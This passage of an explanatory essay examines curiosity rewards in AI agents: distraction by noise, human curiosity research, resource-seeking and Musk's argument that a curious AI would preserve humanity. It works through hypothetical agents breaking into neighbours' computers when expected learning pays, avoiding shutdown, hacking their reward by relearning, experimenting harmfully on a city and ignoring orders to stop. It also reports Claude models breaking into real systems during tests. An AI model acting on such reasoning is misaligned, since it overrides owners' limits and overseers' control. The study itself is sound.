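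Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared simulated agents that sought novelty, surprise or information gain, and one with no curiosity reward. They fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty explained people's choices best, followed by information gain. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% by the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Novelty-seeking explains the persistence because the region had so many pictures that most of them remained fairly unfamiliar. An agent seeking information gain would have lost interest once it had learned that the buttons led to random places.

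In an earlier experiment, *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), 12 people searched for a goal among ten other locations in an environment with no randomness. Novelty again explained their exploration better than surprise did. But the least visited places were also the ones nearest the goal, so seeking novelty was a good strategy. People seem to have sought novelty in the later experiment too, even though it was a poor strategy there.

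### Why the human results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Poli and colleagues also found that novelty affected where people went next more than learning progress did, and the people in Ten and colleagues' game made plenty of guesses about the random monsters. The findings differ mainly on whether people eventually stop.

Hope of a reward explains much of this behavior. Modirshanechi and colleagues assigned the goal values at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that people explored more because they hoped to find something better. Searching the random region made sense for the 2-franc group, because they knew that better goals existed and could be anywhere they had not yet looked. Someone moving at random among 50 pictures needs about 225 moves on average to see them all. The apparent attraction to noise could therefore partly be a reasonable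 search for a better goal.

This cannot explain why people in the 4-franc group went back, since they had already found the best goal. But the group had only 17 people, and the only penalty for extra moves was the time they took. Some may have been bored with repeating the same route or wanted to see what else was there.

Instructions also matter. Telling people to learn about everything increased the share of guesses they spent on random monsters by more than half. Modirshanechi and colleagues did not ask people to learn, but told them about three goals, and each participant found only one. Both experiments gave people a reason to think there was more to discover.

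The most important difference may be what the noise looked like. Random monsters give a player nothing except "right" or "wrong", whereas the random region kept showing people different pictures. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare it to switching TV channels rather than passively watching static, and to scrolling through social media. This fits the two-appraisal model of interest quite well, because static is new but makes no sense, while a picture can be new and easy to understand even when nobody could have predicted that it would come next. People may be good at ignoring noise except when it is a random sequence of things they can understand.

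People may also have needed more time. In Poli and colleagues' game, the pull of novelty weakened over an average of 74 turns with only three characters. Fifty pictures would take much longer to become familiar. A better test would remove the money, let people stop whenever they liked, and vary only whether the random region contained two pictures or 50.

### Things that are learnable but trivial

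Rewarding learning progress does not help an agent avoid trivia, because trivia is often easy to learn. Suppose a warehouse holds a million lamps like the one described earlier, each with its own code of eight red or green flashes. An agent learns 8 bits from each lamp, so one rewarded for information gain could study them all. A person would probably stop after three or four, having realized that the rest would be much the same.

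Rewarding compression progress would not help much either. The agent would earn a large reward for noticing that the lamps all repeat after eight flashes, but it would keep earning a smaller reward for each new code.

A similar difficulty shows up in real games. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compares adults, children and artificial agents exploring the same game. The people who achieved more tended to visit a wider variety of situations and to have more influence over what happened next. Information gain was less closely related to success, possibly because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions, such as watering a door, only teach the player that nothing happens.

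*OMNI* (2023), whose full title refers to "models of human notions of interestingness", proposes using human taste to filter tasks. The idea is that a language model has been trained on enough human writing to imitate people's judgements about what is interesting. The system first measures learning progress on each available task. It then gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well, with some examples of how to choose, and has it classify the other tasks as interesting or boring. The system multiplies the chance of practising each boring task by 0.001, so the agent spends most of its time on tasks that are both learnable and interesting. In the warehouse, the language model would presumably classify the fifth lamp as boring because the agent had already mastered four others.

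The OMNI experiments included Crafter, a simple survival game, and used a version of GPT-3 that is now very old. Agents trained with the filter did better than agents that practised random tasks or chose tasks by learning progress alone. This is some evidence that human judgements of interest contain useful information that learning progress leaves out.

The filter is less effective when boring tasks far outnumber interesting ones. A million boring tasks, each with a weight of 0.001, have the same total weight as 1,000 interesting ones. If there were only 100 interesting tasks and learning progress were equal across tasks, the agent would spend about 91% of its practice on boring ones. The designers could use a smaller weight, or have the language model suggest interesting tasks instead of removing dull ones from a list. *OMNI* also covers a case with unlimited possible tasks, which no system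 could check in full.

Later systems do not always keep the filter. MAGELLAN predicts learning progress, which could help an agent avoid wasting time on goals it cannot learn. But an agent guided by accurate predictions of progress would still favour the next lamp, because those predictions do not measure whether something is worth learning.

Human taste is also an imperfect guide to what is worth learning. People find celebrity gossip interesting, and many find tax law dull even when they need to know it. A language model that imitates people would pass on these preferences, and it may imitate people poorly. Some of the language models in the potion-brewing game chose goals quite differently from people, although choosing one's own goals is a different task from identifying what people find interesting.

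The table shows which distractions should hold an agent's attention indefinitely if the agent has enough time to learn whatever there is to learn and treats each new picture or lamp as a new thing.

| Reward | The same coin, tossed repeatedly | Endless new random pictures | Endless lamps with different codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based novelty | Attraction fades | Attraction lasts | Attraction lasts |
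| Prediction error | Attraction lasts | Attraction lasts | Attraction lasts |
| Information gain or learning progress | Attraction fades | Attraction fades | Attraction lasts |
| Learning progress with OMNI's filter | Attraction fades | Attraction fades | Much weaker attraction |

People probably do not match any single row. They soon tire of coins and would probably tire of lamps, but a stream of new pictures can hold their attention for a surprisingly long time.

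### Whether a capable agent would correct the distraction

Even an agent clever enough to realise that it is learning nothing from a noisy television might keep watching. Whether it does depends on what it is trying to achieve.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, study agents that maximise their curiosity reward perfectly, so poor learning cannot explain their behaviour. They describe a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the machine starts, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. The display responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, so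 playing with it teaches nothing about the machine.

An agent that maximises surprise always chooses to play, however heavily it discounts future rewards. An agent that maximises a count-based novelty reward makes the same choice whenever the reward covers at least 64 steps. Both are pursuing their rewards correctly, because the display supplies more surprise and novelty, so making them more intelligent would only make them better at finding displays.

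Rewards for changes in belief are more reliable but can also go wrong, because the total reward may depend on how the learning is divided into steps. Viteri and colleagues show that total information gain always favours a more informative way of exploring if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each of them some chance of being the real one, and it does not discount later rewards. Real agents usually discount later rewards, and the proof covers only how much an agent learns, not whether what it learns is useful.

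An agent that is mainly pursuing a task, by contrast, loses time on that task when it watches the television, and a better learner should notice this sooner. This may be why some of Burda and colleagues' agents eventually learned to walk past the television and collect the reward at the goal. People do something similar when they realise they have been scrolling for an hour and put their phone in another room, and they can treat their curiosity as a problem because they also care about other things.

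It is reasonable to expect distraction in an agent whose lasting motive is surprise or novelty, even if the agent is very capable. There is much less reason to expect it in a capable agent that had a curiosity reward during training but ended up mainly wanting to do its job. Agents that want to learn are probably more easily distracted by trivia than by noise, and greater ability might make this worse by giving them access to more trivia.

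Distraction would be a poor safeguard, although an agent that spends its time watching static might be less dangerous because it does little else. Distraction makes agents less useful, so developers have a strong incentive to remove it, and the methods described above are attempts to do so.

Wasted effort can also cause harm when someone is relying on the agent. An agent monitoring hospital patients, for example, could miss an emergency while studying the flicker of a faulty screen, even if it has no bad intentions.

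A distracted agent can also disrupt the world around it. When Burda and colleagues had two curious agents play Pong against each other, the rallies became so long that they broke the program running the game. That did no damage outside the laboratory, but an agent curious about all the ways a server can crash could do a great deal, and it might learn something from every crash.

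## Whether curiosity leads to seeking information and resources

A curious agent could do harm with the equipment it already has. A larger worry is that it would set out to get more equipment. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. A curiosity reward pays an agent for observing or learning new things.
2. More sensors, computing power, access and skill let an agent observe and learn more.
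3. Once an agent understands one thing, its interest moves to another, so its demand for these means has no natural end.
4. A capable planner will therefore acquire them, even against people's wishes.

Suppose an agent studies a farm's soil with one probe and learns 10 bits a day. Nine similar probes stand on neighbouring farms. If the agent spent five days breaking into the neighbours' computers, it would learn nothing in that time and 100 bits a day afterwards. Over 30 days it would learn 300 bits with its own probe alone and 2,500 by breaking in. By this argument, it would break in. Whether it actually would depends on how far ahead it plans, what its reward counts, and whether it could ask for the data instead.

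### What people give up for an answer

Any machine with a curiosity reward seeks information by definition. Human research can give some idea of how strongly a mind that wants information will pursue it when the information is useless and getting it has a downside.

*The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) reviews experiments in which people gave something up for information they could not use. In two of them, people played a computerised card game in which certain combinations won money, and many paid a small amount to see the cards early even though this could not change what they won. Crows and monkeys will also give something up for advance news of a reward. In another set of studies, people played a game in which they had to decide when to stop taking risks and keep their winnings. Afterwards they spent effort, time and even money to find out how much more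 they could have won, although the answer had no future use and made them feel worse.

People also accept physical discomfort to satisfy curiosity. Hsee and Ruan gave participants joke pens, some of which delivered a small electric shock when clicked. People clicked more pens when they knew only that some would shock them than when they knew which ones would. Boredom doesn't easily explain that difference, though it might explain why someone plays with a pen. In a study led by Lau, people sometimes chose to risk a shock to learn how a magic trick worked or get the answer to a trivia question. When they did, some of the same reward-related brain regions were active as when they risked a shock for food.

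FitzGibbon and colleagues propose that people can feel an urge for information even when they don't expect to enjoy it, much as an addict can crave a drug that no longer gives pleasure. The brain scans fit this explanation but do not establish it, since activity in the same regions could reflect how valuable people thought the answer was.

These experiments make it plausible that a desire for useless information could outweigh other things an agent cares about. They are much weaker evidence about acquiring resources. Participants could get one answer at a time, and none of the studies offered them a better general way to find things out. Any downsides also fell on the participants themselves. The closest the review comes to unauthorised access is Kruger and Evans's work on people who would eavesdrop on a conversation about themselves even though they expected to hear something unkind.

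Kruger and Evans also found that people wanted unpleasant information more when they could have it immediately than when they would have to wait. Someone that eager to know what is in the soil today may not spend five days learning nothing in order to learn faster next week. A machine might have the same desire without the impatience, so human behaviour could lead us to underestimate how much time a curious machine would invest in learning faster later.

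### More equipment or easier questions

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, makes the second step explicit. Csaky proposes building agents that earn reward for learning progress, and argues that this "creates pressure for *capability expansion*". If poor eyesight is what limits the agent's learning, it should get better sensors, and if memory limits it, it should get more memory. In a simplified form, the agent maximises

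Σ *γ*^(*t*−1) × (learning progress − costs)

where *t* is the time step and *γ* is a number that makes later rewards count for less. The costs cover observing, acting, computing and keeping memories, each multiplied by a weight that the designer sets.

Csaky predicts that a curiosity-driven agent will put resources into better sensors, actions and communication until the extra learning no longer justifies the resources used. The prediction would be wrong if the agent never made improvements that were clearly worth the resources, or kept making them no matter how many resources they took. Csaky describes how to test this in small grid worlds, where an agent divides a budget between observing, acting and thinking, but has not yet reported any results.

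The costs in the formula do limit the agent, but they include only its own costs. An hour of computing counts the same whether the agent rented the computer or broke into it, and the formula leaves out the owner's loss. A designer who wanted the agent to respect ownership would have to add that separately.

Csaky also speculates that an agent aware of its limits may be most curious about what it would discover if it removed them. But Csaky thinks an agent can be curious only about what it can sense, understand and act on, so hardly anyone a thousand years ago could have been curious about differential topology, a modern branch of mathematics. If both ideas are right, a curious agent would tend to want the next improvement within reach rather than unlimited power all at once.

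Human interest suggests an alternative that uses fewer resources. Someone who lacks coping potential in the broad sense, which includes having the means to deal with something, can choose an easier option. Similarly, if one plot became too difficult to learn from, the farm agent could move its probe to another and continue learning at 10 bits a day.

Easier material removes an agent's need for better equipment if the original material was too difficult, but not if the equipment limits how much the agent can learn. Even in easy soil, an agent learns more from ten probes than from one. An agent that maximises its total reward would prefer both easier material and better equipment.

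People do not generally treat interest as something to maximise. Someone who enjoys studying the insects in their garden rarely concludes that ten gardens would be ten times better. The appraisal model explains why a person feels interested in something, but it does not imply that they try to maximise the total interest in their life. The human research therefore does not support the second step, which depends on a feature of reward-maximising machines.

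### Whether the demand for information ends

FitzGibbon and colleagues point out that an answer can reveal further questions, so that seeking information sustains itself. For example, someone who learns the wren's song begins to notice the other birds. Eating, by contrast, removes the desire for food for a few hours. People still stop seeking information because they get tired and have other things to do.

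For a machine, the limit on seeking information depends on how much there is to learn. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) compares two cases. An agent that knows it will face one of *K* arcade games needs at most log₂ *K* bits to identify which one, so 64 games would require at most 6 bits. A robot that might operate anywhere would typically need an infinite or extremely large number of bits to identify its environment. No real agent could store that much, so the robot would have to choose what to remember or find more memory.

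A designer might therefore limit the reward to a fixed set of questions. Suppose the farm agent earns reward only for learning about one field, which holds 500 bits of information. It needs 50 days to collect them with one probe. If it broke in to get extra probes, it could finish in 10 days, including five for the break-in. But if it plans over a year and values later rewards as much as earlier ones, the extra probes gain it nothing, because it earns 500 bits either way.

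The limit works less well if the agent prefers earlier rewards. If reward loses 1% of its value each day, the slow plan is worth about 395 bits and the fast one about 466, so the agent would again have a reason to break in. Even then, the advantage is small and temporary compared with what it would be if the agent could keep learning forever.

The limit must also apply to which kinds of learning are rewarded. Putting the agent in a closed simulation would not be enough if it were rewarded for learning anything at all, because it would then be rewarded for learning about the program that runs the simulation. An agent rewarded only for working out which of 64 games it is playing gets no reward for studying the computer itself, though it might still do so if that helped it identify the game.

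### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known argument that AI systems will acquire resources comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro doesn't mention curiosity rewards in this argument.

The main example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. It chooses the actions that seem most likely to achieve this. The robot has a reason to want more computing power, which would improve its search for good moves, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks, so it will do these things if they are the best way to win more games.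 Omohundro also expects such systems to acquire information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

Real chess programs have not behaved like this. Stockfish plays better than any human, but it can only choose moves, and it has no representation of banks or of other people's computers. The argument therefore applies only to agents that can act in many ways and foresee the results. The chess example is less reassuring about AI agents that use web browsers, write programs and spend money.

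The agent must also plan far enough ahead. With a five-day horizon, the farm agent expects 50 bits from staying put and nothing from breaking in. With a six-day horizon, it expects 60 bits from staying put and 100 from breaking in. A short horizon can therefore be an effective safeguard, but developers have good reason to lengthen it because they want agents to complete long projects.

An agent that wants more probes does not have to steal them. Suppose that asking the neighbours takes one day and works half the time. The agent should ask first, unless asking would make the neighbours more watchful. If they refuse, it could break in, but suppose that neighbours who catch it will switch it off permanently before it learns anything more. Over a long enough period, ten probes bring ten times as much reward as one, so an agent that cares only about its total expected learning should break in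 unless the chance of capture is above about 90%.

That alarming number comes from assuming that the agent cares about nothing else, so it treats the neighbours' wishes only as obstacles. An agent that also cared about doing what its owners or their neighbours wanted could reject the plan at any level of risk. The fourth step therefore depends mostly on what else the agent values, which neither a curiosity reward nor research on human interest can settle.

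A 2008 talk by Omohundro, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes another way the prediction could fail. A chess-playing robot might count its wins in an internal register. If its goal were to make that register as large as possible, it could just increase the number and stop playing. Rewards for learning progress have a similar weakness. An agent able to edit its own memory could forget a lamp's eight-flash code, relearn it and receive another 8 bits of reward, as many times as it liked. It would need no new sensors to do this, but it would still have a reason to keep its computer running.

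### Perfect knowledge-seekers

Some theorists have studied what an ideal information-seeker would do. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau defined an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, without a teacher or outside reward. The agent sought observations to which it assigned low probability. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains that this is equivalent to seeking knowledge only if the world has no randomness. To address this limitation, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter defined an agent that seeks information gain in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013).

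The later agent starts by considering every environment that a computer program could generate, including random ones, and assigns higher probability to simpler environments. It then acts to reduce its uncertainty about which one it is in. Orseau and colleagues proved that it eventually learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take. It does not treat noise as information, and it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

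Avoiding traps looks a little like self-protection. An agent that has been switched off learns nothing more, so a knowledge-seeker that understood this would have a reason to prevent being switched off. But the theorem is about traps in general and doesn't cover how the agent would treat the people who might switch it off.

The mathematics gives less support to the idea that such an agent would collect resources. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a framework in which the agent receives one of a finite number of possible observations at each step and seeks information until a set time. If there are 1,024 possible observations, the agent can gain at most 10 bits per step, whatever it owns. The theory also assumes the agent can do calculations that no real computer could complete, so a faster computer would not help it.

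The agent in Orseau and colleagues' proofs might still rearrange the world to make each observation more informative, for instance by pointing its one camera at the readout of a much better instrument. Real agents would have further reasons to acquire things, because they have limited computing power and can often add sensors, but the proofs don't model either condition.

### What curiosity adds to other goals

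A curiosity reward may not make much difference if a chess robot would seek resources anyway. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats resources, information and improvements to an agent's own thinking as forms of power, because each makes the agent better able to achieve its goals. A chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible can always use more of all three, even without a curiosity reward.

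Curiosity could matter more in the many tasks that do have an end. Suppose the farm agent's job is to choose between wheat and barley. The right crop will bring in £1,000 and the wrong one nothing. The agent is 80% sure that wheat is right, so it expects £800. A soil test that settled the question would raise that to £1,000, so the value of the information is £200, which is the most the agent should pay for the test. After that, more tests cannot improve its decision, so it has no reason to seek the neighbours' probes.

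With a curiosity reward, the agent would still gain something from each new measurement after it had chosen the crop, so its job would have no end. How much trouble this caused would depend on the size of the reward. If the agent valued each bit at a penny, the nine extra probes would be worth 90 pence a day to it, and a modest cost or penalty might be enough to deter it. At £10 a bit, they would be worth £900 a day, nearly as much as the whole crop.

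Curiosity also changes what information an agent would want. The chess robot has no reason to open a colleague's diary unless it could help the robot win at chess, but a curious agent has a reason to open it anyway. Curiosity might therefore make an agent intrude on things it has no use for more than it increases the agent's demand for money or computers.

### Whether a capable agent would be curious

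All this assumes that a highly capable agent would desire information. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous, doubt this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for their book. They accept that a superintelligence would have to investigate things it did not understand, but they think it would most likely do so by calculating the value of information, without taking pleasure in discovery.

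Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could learn general rules for when to investigate something unexpected. They are answering the objection that nobody can calculate the value of an unexpected discovery, since someone who digs up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity may find buried treasure. The machine might always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, investigate odd patches of ground only when digging takes little effort, and adjust these rules as it saw which investigations proved useful. Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity is poorly adapted to modern knowledge. The mathematics of lightning often bores students, although it is far more useful than a story about Thor.

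Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. This is harder to accept because it seems to conflict with another of their arguments. They argue that an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes would refuse to start wanting happiness, since it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake should refuse to give up that desire. An AI would replace its curiosity only if curiosity were just a means to something else it wanted, or if it had other goals that mattered much more. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their prediction is not guaranteed, and that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did.

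The essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes much the same case, and it drew opposing replies. One commenter grants that a superintelligence could use planning to arrive at curious behaviour, but asks how it would become superintelligent in the first place. Because curiosity rewards help a system improve through free play when other rewards are scarce, the commenter expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives unless developers make a serious effort to avoid them.

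Some people expect developers to build curiosity into AI systems because training in a complex environment seems to require it. Some of them think this would be bad for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, because a curious system would sometimes have to choose between people's interests and its own questions. For example, an AI running a drug trial might see that the drug works and still want to know what would happen to the untreated patients over another year. An AI that sought information only to help the patients would end the trial and give everyone the drug.

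Another reply to the essay is that training may not need curiosity at all. A kitten has to play because it cannot inherit an adult cat's skills, whereas engineers can copy a trained network into any number of robots. Those robots can pool their experience and learn from records of what people have already tried. Each robot might even fanatically follow one hypothesis until it succeeded or failed, while the shared network learned from the results. The group would explore effectively even if no single robot were curious.

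Language models give some support to this reply. They learned a great deal from human writing without exploring anything, and Amayuelas and colleagues argue that task rewards, rather than any expectation of learning, still determine what most current agents do. Curiosity rewards therefore do not seem essential for fairly high capability. They may become more important as developers ask agents to discover things that no human has recorded.

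The two sides are also partly describing different stages of a system's development. Developers could use a curiosity reward early in training and remove it once the system could judge for itself what was worth finding out. Whether a desire for information would survive that change needs to be tested, and the answer could differ between systems.

### Unauthorised access so far

Nobody appears to have identified a curiosity reward as the cause of any documented case in which an AI agent gained unauthorised access to a system. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted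 evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their assigned tasks. That explanation fits Omohundro's argument better than it fits an argument about curiosity, but only loosely, because breaking into systems can be part of the task in a security test rather than a means to an unrelated goal.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that curiosity is safe. Few deployed agents may act on a curiosity reward, in which case there would be few incidents to find even if such rewards were dangerous. Investigators could also miss an incident, because an agent that breaks into a database out of curiosity may behave just like an agent that expects the database to help with its task.

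Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test that could separate the two. When several actions are about equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the most informative one, and this preference should disappear when researchers remove the curiosity signal. Researchers could adapt this test by giving an agent an easy task on a computer that also holds a locked folder, and truthfully telling it that the folder is irrelevant to the task. They would need to compare it with a second agent trained the same way but without the curiosity reward, because switching off the reward after training might leave an acquired motive in place. If only the first agent regularly broke into the folder, the reward would be the likely cause.

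## Whether a curious AI would preserve people because they are interesting

An agent that breaks into a neighbour's computer to learn more about soil might also want the neighbour to stay alive so that it can learn about people. Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that curiosity could protect humanity in roughly this way.

### Musk's argument

In a July 2023 talk about his new AI company, xAI, Musk said that the safest approach was probably to build an AI that was "maximally curious" and truthful. He reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined (Fortune, 2023). *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a critique by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Musk preferred this to programming a morality into the AI because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

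Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be curious about everything in it, including humanity's future, which it could learn about only if humanity survived. Patel asked why the AI would not prefer whatever it could turn people into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would only slightly increase the number of robots or solar cells, and the AI would lose the chance to see how people develop.

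An AI that could build anywhere in the solar system would gain very little energy by clearing people off Earth, which intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Even a mild interest in people might outweigh that gain. But a new superintelligence would probably start out on Earth, where people occupy the land and use the electricity, so it would have to give up much more to leave them alone during that period.

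Musk told Patel that these were only probabilities, and he does not expect people to control an AI far more intelligent than they are. According to a Chinese report, 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said again in an interview broadcast in October 2026 that a curious AI might prefer to see humanity continue and spread to other planets.

In December, Musk told Tablet magazine that a superintelligence might watch wars between countries much as people take notes on fighting chimpanzees. He also wanted to give AI values such as freedom of thought, and praised a proposal that AI should maximise humanity's freedom of action. These remarks come from a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). An AI that aimed to maximise human freedom would have a reason to protect people whether or not it was curious. Adding that aim may improve Musk's plan, but it does not strengthen the argument that curiosity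 would lead an AI to preserve people.

The GitHub user danieltjw goes further than Musk, proposing an "Interesting World hypothesis" that an independent AI would give people more autonomy because this would make its own surroundings more stimulating.

Curiosity alone would protect people only if the AI found them interesting and stayed interested. Preserving them would also have to be the best way to satisfy that interest, and the AI would have to treat well whatever interested it.

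### Whether people would interest the AI, and for how long

Most people would agree with Musk that humanity is more interesting than rocks, but they are judging as humans. Film experts and novices disagreed about how interesting the same clips were, and a superintelligence would presumably differ from both groups far more than they differ from each other. An AI that had read most of what people have written might find human life familiar and be more interested in the geology of Mars, which it knew less about. Or, like the film experts, it might find human life more interesting because it understood it better. The research on humans gives a reason to expect that an AI's knowledge would affect what interests it, but doesn't show whether that would favor humanity.

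The definition of curiosity matters at least as much. An AI rewarded for prediction error would prefer random letters to almost anything a person would want to write, because it can't predict them, just as it can't predict the static on a noisy television. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "superstimulus" like this, something that people would find very boring but that scores higher than people do. An AI rewarded for learning would ignore the random letters, but the warehouse of lamps could still interest it as much as people do.

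Even if the AI's taste resembled ours, people would have to be more interesting than every alternative, not just more interesting than rocks, as the blogger Zvi points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk told Patel that the extra robots would be identical to each other, but Zvi notes that an AI that wanted variety could build different ones. Alexander asks whether people are more interesting than sentient lizard-people would be, especially to an AI that had already studied people for a thousand years.

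People tend to lose interest in things once they understand them, and rewards for learning similarly decline as less remains to be learned. Alexander gives the example of scientists who set up colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats. Once they had seen what happened, they went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long rats struggle before drowning.

One reply is that people keep producing new things to learn about. A historian can spend forty years on one city without running out of material, and its residents add more every day. An AI could read the archives much faster, but it could not read records that people had yet to produce.

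How far curiosity would lead an AI to preserve people depends on what it counts as learning. If every new fact counts, the AI can always learn more from people, but it can also always learn more from a field of weeds. If only general principles count, people stand out more, but the AI might learn the principles they can teach it within a few years and then have little left to learn from them. Musk's argument needs a reward between these extremes, so that the AI keeps learning things worth knowing from people but not from weeds. People might qualify because they invent things and change their behaviour in response to what they learn about themselves, but none of the standard curiosity rewards makes this distinction.

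### Watching, experimenting on or simulating a city

Suppose an agent is rewarded only for learning progress, and a city is the one thing it can study. It must choose one of three plans and stick to it:

- Watching: the agent follows the city through cameras and public records. It earns 100 points a day for as long as the city lasts.
- Experimenting: the agent closes bridges, spreads false rumours and cuts off the water to see what people do. It earns 300 points a day, but after 50 days the city has collapsed and the agent can learn nothing more from it.
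- Simulating: the agent spends 20 days copying the city into a computer, earning nothing. It then earns 200 points a day for 150 days, by which time it has learned everything the simulation can teach it.

The table gives the total reward from each plan.

| Plan | After 60 days | After 200 days | After 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 6,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Experimenting | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
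| Simulating | 8,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

An agent that plans 60 days ahead will experiment, one that plans 200 days ahead will simulate, and one that plans 400 days ahead will watch. These numbers are invented, but the reasons one plan is better than another would also apply to a real agent.

A curious agent would choose to watch the city if it is patient and can keep learning things there that it could not learn otherwise. Nobody can rerun history, so a patient agent has a reason not to destroy something it may later have questions about. It might also avoid interfering because it wants to know what people do when left alone, just as a birdwatcher sits in a hide to avoid disturbing the birds. But this would protect people only in part, because an agent that refused to disturb the city would not warn it about an epidemic either.

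A patient agent is still a danger to the city if it can switch from watching to experimenting. Over 400 days, it could watch for the first 350 and experiment for the last 50, earning 50,000 points instead of the 40,000 it would earn by only watching. An agent with no end date has no final 50 days in which to switch, but it may still prefer earlier rewards. If reward loses 1% of its value each day, experimenting from the start is worth about 11,850 points, compared with 10,000 for watching forever.

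Experimenting can also reveal causes. If shops fail after a bridge happens to close, they might have failed anyway. An agent can find out whether closures cause failures by closing the bridge at a randomly chosen time. It would have less to lose from ruining one city if it had a thousand similar ones. Alexander imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group. Many experiments are harmless, and an agent might learn a lot by changing the bus timetable. But a learning reward favors changing the timetable over cutting off the water only if the agent learns more from it in total, now and later.

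A curious AI would do better to simulate people than to preserve them if the simulations were accurate enough and took few enough resources. Alexander doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study people. An AI might instead dissect a few thousand of them, work out the basic principles, and run many simulations, perhaps with simulated people as crude as those in the computer game *SimCity*.

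However, a simulation can only work out the consequences of what the agent has put into it. If the agent is rewarded for predicting the real city, it has to keep checking the simulation against real people, which gives it a reason to preserve them. If it gets as much reward for learning about simulated people, it no longer has that reason, and it can generate new cities for as long as it has computing power.

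A real agent would also have the fourth option of studying something else. Zvi sees no reason to think that leaving people alone is the best way for an AI to get interesting experiences out of the universe. Alexander predicts, half-jokingly, that a maximally curious superintelligence would eventually tire of intelligent life and take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

### Whether interest leads to good treatment

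One of Alexander's objections is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. Scientists learn more by breeding mutant flies and dissecting them than by leaving flies alone, so they may harm flies without disliking them.

People can also be interested in things they dislike, such as disturbing paintings and car crashes. If an AI's interest worked the same way, it might find a famine more interesting than a good harvest.

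This evidence bears on AI only by analogy, and people who are drawn to look at harm, such as drivers who slow down for a crash, do not go on to cause more of it. But the argument against Musk does not depend on the analogy, because the standard curiosity rewards do not account for how the people being studied feel. Fortune compares Musk's idea to "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer wipes out humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. The story illustrates how an owner can want to keep something and still treat it badly, though it is not evidence of what an AI would do.

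Musk's best counterexample is the chimpanzee. He told Patel that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set up protected areas for them. Birdwatchers also campaign to save marshes, so interest and protection do sometimes go together. But people who protect chimpanzees usually care what happens to them as well as finding them interesting. People have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories, partly because their resemblance to us made them useful to study. Patel also pointed out that people who are trying to understand the universe are not trying to expand chimpanzees' territory.

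Danieltjw's hypothesis is less reassuring because freedom is not the only thing that makes people interesting. Free people write more varied books and start stranger businesses than prisoners, so a curious AI could have some reason to want a free and prosperous society. But people under siege also do unexpected things. Zvi asks whether people would have a good time if an AI arranged their lives to be as interesting as possible to itself. They might enjoy parts of it, since variety and welfare partly overlap, but curiosity alone would give the AI no reason to stop when making their lives more interesting no longer made them better.

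### The kind of curiosity that training would produce

Alexander also doubts that developers could make an AI maximally curious in the way they intended. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, which many different motives could produce. An AI rewarded for uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune might come to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system. It could be most certain of that if the solar system were empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people having children because children would complicate what it is studying.

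Both examples are far-fetched, but they illustrate the difference between a training reward and an acquired motive. In each case, the AI would have passed every test of curiosity its developers gave it.

Alexander accepts that every AI company has this problem, but thinks a plan based on curiosity makes it harder to solve. Developers can practise on an AI that follows orders, because such systems are already useful for office work. They can also tell it to act curious and then to stop if it starts vivisecting people, whereas an AI whose basic aim is to satisfy its curiosity might not stop when told.

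One objection is that an obedient AI gives a lot of power to whoever commands it. Alexander answers that Musk would exercise the same power by choosing the AI's goal, and could not reverse the choice.

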